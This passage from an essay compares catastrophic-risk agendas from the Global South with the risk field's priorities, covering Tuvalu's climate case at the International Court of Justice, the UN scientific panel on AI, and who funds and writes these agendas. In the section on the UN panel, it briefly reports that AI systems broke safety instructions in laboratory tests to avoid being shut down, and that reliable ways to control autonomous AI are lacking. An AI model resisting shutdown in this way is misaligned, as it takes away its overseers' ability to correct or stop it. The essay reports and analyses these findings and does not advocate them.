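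UN Secretary-General António Guterres introduced a new scientific panel on AI at the New Delhi summit. He asked for "less hype, less fear" and more evidence, according to Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*.

### The island states' case

Small island states are trying to survive, a narrower aim than that of any of these agendas. In 2019 law students at the University of the South Pacific began campaigning to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. Vanuatu's government took up the idea and won support from other countries. In March 2023 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to ask the court what international law requires countries to do about climate change, and what should happen if they cause serious harm.

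The island states argued that the countries responsible for most emissions owed a duty to those that would suffer most. They didn't ask the court to rank climate change against other dangers. Donors in the risk field usually compare a different kind of claim, and can leave Tuvalu out if they decide that money saves more lives elsewhere. But a country that has damaged its neighbour still owes that neighbour, even if it helps somebody else at lower cost.

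The court largely agreed with them in its advisory opinion of July 2025. It called climate change "an existential problem of planetary proportions" and found that every country has a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. A country that breaches this duty may have to pay compensation, though the injured country must show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and its losses. This will be difficult because almost every country has contributed to warming. The opinion is not binding, but national courts and negotiators can use it.

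The court also found that a country would not necessarily stop being a state if it lost one of the things that make it one, such as its territory. Tuvalu could in principle keep its UN seat and fishing rights after its people had left, which would prevent some of the losses that the death thresholds don't count. Its people would still need somewhere to live. A treaty with Australia allows up to 280 Tuvaluans a year to settle there, and at that rate it would take about 36 years for all 10,000 to move. Most of the population entered the first ballot in 2025.

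The hearings also divided the Global South. India argued that the court should not create duties beyond those in existing climate agreements, and China and the United States took similar positions. In Paris, India had defended its right to burn coal to reduce poverty, but burning Indian coal raises sea levels for island states just as burning American oil does.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

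In August 2025, the General Assembly passed a resolution creating both an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the panel that Guterres introduced (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their job is to assess research on the opportunities and risks of AI without recommending particular policies. They first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report that July.

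The panel's membership is much broader geographically than that of most expert groups on AI risk. Of its 40 members, eight come from African countries and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. In the 2026 Delphi study, those two regions supplied five of the 211 experts whose region is known. No panel member comes from a Pacific island state. Some members also work outside the country they are listed under. Rita Orji of Nigeria teaches at a Canadian university, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Hoda Heidari of Iran teach at American ones.

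The United Nations panel has a broader membership, and its report still covers catastrophic risks. The report says that reliable ways to control highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. In a statement that the United Nations (2026) released with the report, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, said the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. The other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the panel often cites. The panel's report is therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than the list of countries suggests.

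The panel also covers at length harms that the risk field seldom discusses. It cites an estimate that in 11 countries of the Global South, 1.2 million children have had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes. None of these children would count under a definition of catastrophe based on deaths or dollars. Translation software has also turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia.

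The panel's view of power is close to that of the African agenda. It argues that access to AI isn't enough if a country can't influence how companies build it, and reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. It also thinks poorer countries are more vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer means of coping with an attack. Its suggestions include regional safety institutes, shared computing power and support for developers who adapt open models to local needs.

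The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it can't examine autonomous weapons or military uses of biology and chemistry. Yet armed drones are among the dangers that Segun and colleagues describe in Africa. A government worried about an AI arms race will have to raise the issue in another forum.

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to IISD (2026). At the report's launch, Guterres promised proposals to help countries "build the capacity to adequately deal with this technology", the United Nations (2026) reported. The panel plans to publish its first full report in 2027.

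### Comparing the agendas with the risk field's list

The table shows which threats play a large part in each agenda and which appear only briefly. A dash means a threat has little or no role. The island states' column refers to their court case.

| Threat | Risk field | Segun and colleagues | Abungu and colleagues | Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues | Island states | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
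| Loss of control over AI | Large | Brief | Large | – | – | Large |
| Nuclear or volcanic winter | Large | – | – | Large | – | – |
| Pandemics | Large | – | – | – | – | Brief |
| Climate change | Large | Brief | – | – | Large | Brief |
| Loss of a nation's territory | – | – | – | – | Large | – |
| Election interference and disinformation | Brief | Large | – | – | – | Large |
| Dependence on foreign AI companies | – | Large | – | – | – | Large |
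| Job losses from AI | Brief | Large | – | – | – | Large |
| AI failures in neglected languages | Brief | Large | – | – | – | Large |
| Military AI | Brief | Large | – | – | – | Outside its mandate |

The dashes mean less than the other entries, because a document on one subject, such as a paper about AI in Africa or a lawsuit about emissions, has little reason to discuss unrelated risks. For example, none of the agendas gives pandemics much space, even though in the UN's 2024 survey respondents in Sub-Saharan Africa ranked new pandemics higher than respondents in any other region did. Health agencies such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention already work on pandemics and have their own agendas.

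The agendas share the risk field's concerns about loss of control, nuclear winter and climate change. They also include dependence on foreign companies and the loss of a nation's territory, which the field has mostly left out. A country's disappearance is a catastrophe for its people by almost any standard, while dependence on foreign companies is more like a weakness that could make other disasters worse. If a foreign company withdrew its service during a crisis, or an AI system that a government depended on began to fail, officials might be unable to repair or replace it.

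The order of priorities changes most clearly among AI risks. Segun and colleagues put elections, jobs and dependence well ahead of loss of control, while Abungu and colleagues do the reverse. The UN panel discusses them all without ranking them. None of the agendas calls loss of control a false or purely Northern concern. Their main complaint is about what else governments and researchers ignore and who gets to decide.

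### Who writes the agendas

Many of these researchers have close ties to institutions in rich countries. Five of the 25 people who wrote the African agenda list employers in Britain, Canada or Luxembourg. One of the five, Tegawendé Bissyandé, also sits on the UN panel as its member from Burkina Faso. Abungu and Adan listed Cambridge as well as ILINA as affiliations when they wrote about highly capable AI, and Haydn Belfield, who had defended longtermism against Torres, commented on their draft. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic organization, helped pay for the UN panel.

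Riesgos Catastróficos Globales belongs to the same network. Torres Celis, Sevilla and colleagues (2023) shared their *Infographics of the Report food security in Argentina* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a later post was titled "Riesgos Catastróficos Globales needs funding". The group evidently hoped that the community that finances much of the risk field would support it.

The two agendas most similar to the field's list, on loss of control and nuclear winter, come from people who work closely with the field. The African agenda, most of whose authors work at African institutions, differs most from that list. A critic could conclude that researchers in the Global South agree with the field mainly when they have trained with it or want its funding.

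This may be partly true, but the influence could also run the other way. Someone in Nairobi who already worries about uncontrollable AI will look for colleagues, and most of them are in Britain and the United States. Abungu and Adan co-wrote both African papers, which also suggests that people with Northern posts don't simply repeat Northern priorities. It would be unfair to treat Kenyan researchers as authentic only when they disagree with Cambridge. Still, agreement between the field and its partners shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The UN panel's agreement counts for somewhat more because governments, rather than the field's donors, chose its members.

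### When governments put development first

Governments have interests that differ from those of their citizens, and they can use "development" as a reason to avoid scrutiny. Abungu and colleagues warned in 2023 that if governments come to believe highly capable AI is essential for growth, they may press for weaker international rules, relax privacy law to attract AI companies, and let companies keep paying data workers very little. Developers facing strict rules at home could then move their work to countries with looser ones. India's principle of "innovation over restraint" is a mild version of the same reasoning.

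The argument for development is often good, as the dispute over AIDS drugs shows. Patients in South Africa needed cheap medicine, and patent rules blocked it. A fair test of an exemption is who gains from it and who bears the risk. When a government copied a drug, its own citizens gained and a foreign company lost some profit. When a country burns more coal, some of the damage falls on other countries, such as Tuvalu. If a country let a company train a dangerous AI system without oversight, the country would gain the investment, but people everywhere would share the danger, including those in poor countries with no part in the decision.

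Most of what Segun and colleagues request is easy to support because it would both help African countries develop and make a global disaster a little less likely. This includes an African testing institute, safety tests in African languages and more computing power for evaluations. Looser rules for the most advanced models would not achieve both aims.

Rich countries make similar arguments when it suits them, as the United States did before the International Court of Justice, so this fault isn't unique to the South. Abungu and colleagues recommend including governments from the Global South in negotiations from the start, because those that have to fight for a place will distrust whatever the others propose. They also suggest training officials, so that ministers who hear about growth from AI companies also hear about the risks from someone else.
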